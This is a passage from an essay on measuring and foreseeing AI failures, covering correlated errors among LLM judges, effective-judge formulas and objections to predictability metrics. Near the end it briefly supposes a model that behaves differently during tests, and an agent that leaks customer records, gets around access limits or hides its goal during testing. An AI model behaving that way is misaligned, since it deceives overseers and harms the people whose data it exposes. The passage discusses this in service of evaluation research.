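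observed agreement = average over questions of the sum of p₁ × p₂ over all options,

expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the right option. CAPA then applies the kappa formula to these two figures. In the worker and checker example, suppose there are four options, both models are always certain, kappa is 0.5 and 60% of the joint errors match. Observed agreement is 0.888, expected agreement is 0.813 and CAPA is 0.40. It is lower than kappa because some of the joint errors are different wrong answers.

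Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. They measured similarity between models with CAPA, calculated from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had done better on the multiple-choice test.

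They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The study covers only multiple-choice questions. Its calculation of expected agreement assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, so some of the similarity may come from the questions themselves.

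Newer models show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. They were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five smaller open-weight judges had an accuracy of 66% and an error correlation of 0.20. To express the loss, the study uses the formula

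effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation),

which gives 3/2.12, or about 1.4, for the three leading models.

Wrong labels could account for much of this correlation. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges otherwise erred independently, judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would still show a correlation of about 0.43, because they would all be marked wrong for choosing the better response on the mislabeled items. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels only on the weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide it. Wrong labels could also exaggerate the trend with capability in the 2025 studies, because they cause a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

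*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between general language models and a different kind of judge, but it can't rule out that all of them had missed the human raters' unstated conventions. However, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which scored how far models deviated on 62 tasks, found almost no correlation (0.12) between the scores of the two best models, Claude and Gemini. The weaker models' scores had an average correlation of 0.90.

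Correlations between pairs can also hide what happens in a larger group. Here are two groups of three models, A, B and C, answering four questions:

| Question | Models wrong in group 1 | Models wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each model is wrong half the time and every pair has a correlation of zero. If a person reviews every question on which the models disagree, no shared error goes unreviewed in group 1, but one does in group 2, on question 1. If the majority decides, group 1 is wrong on three questions and group 2 on one. A developer who knew only the correlations could not choose between the groups.

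Chen therefore recommends directly measuring how often all the models fail together. In one test, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the roughly 2% predicted from their pairwise correlations. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those problems. But 17 is a small number of problems, and a faulty answer key or an overly strict grading program would also make every model look wrong.

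Chen also gave models 79 science questions, both with and without multiple-choice options. For each question, at least one model picked the right answer when given options, but all of them failed on ten questions without the options. When many models take a multiple-choice test, at least one will often guess the right option, so these tests can hide failures that the models share.

### Three objections

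Predicting failures can matter even when a system is capable enough to fail rarely, because the amount of harm also depends on how much people use the system and what they let it do. If its error rate falls to a tenth but people use it ten times as much, it fails as many times as before. If they also stop checking its work, more of those failures do harm. In low-stakes work, there is little point in predicting rare failures, such as those of a spelling checker that is wrong once in 10,000 words.

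Progress has not yet made foreseeability unnecessary, because the reliability of agents has improved much more slowly than their accuracy. The errors that remain may also be more severe. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) found that severe fabrications made up a larger share of the errors of larger open-weight models, but this result lost statistical significance under one adjustment and reversed under another. A stronger argument comes from aviation. When one failure in a billion is too many, testing alone can't establish that a system is safe enough, so engineers have to understand how it could fail even if it hardly ever does.

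Another worry is that developers could improve a predictability score without making anything safer. Constant failure counts as perfect consistency, and constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated. Averages can also hide rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as

1 − probability of breaking a rule × average severity when it does,

with severity from 0.25 for minor harm to 1 for serious harm. An agent that does serious harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that does minor harm in 4%. The researchers therefore leave this score out of their overall average and treat any decline in it as a separate warning.

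Judges can appear more independent while their decisions get worse. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on a fifth of 2,000 response pairs. They mostly chose pairs where judges easily swayed by the order of the responses already favoured the one that the reversal would make wrong. Only 79% of the decisions backed by at least three quarters of the judges were then right. Yet the measured correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The failure was artificial, but a developer watching only the correlation would have thought the group had become more independent.

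Evaluators can make gaming harder by using tasks the developer has not seen, measuring how many errors remain after a fixed amount of review, and reporting accuracy alongside that result. An agent that always fails would do badly on this test, and so would one whose confidence never varies. A model that behaved differently during tests could still pass. The objection is therefore a reason not to rely on any single score, but it doesn't count against trying to foresee failures.

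A system can also pursue a wrong goal predictably. An agent that sent every customer's records to a competitor would be easy to forecast and still unacceptable. Rabanser and colleagues leave value alignment and deliberate attacks out of their study, so a high score on their measures is not evidence of good goals. Predicting this behavior still helps if people can refuse to deploy the agent or cut off its access. It helps much less if the agent can get around those limits or hides its goal during testing.

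Attackers can also use forecasts of failure, as KataGo's opponents did when they exploited its blind spot for loops. Publishing an agent's failure modes would help users know what to check, but it would also show attackers what to try. Where attacks are likely, developers need to fix a known weakness or block attempts to exploit it, as well as warn users about it.
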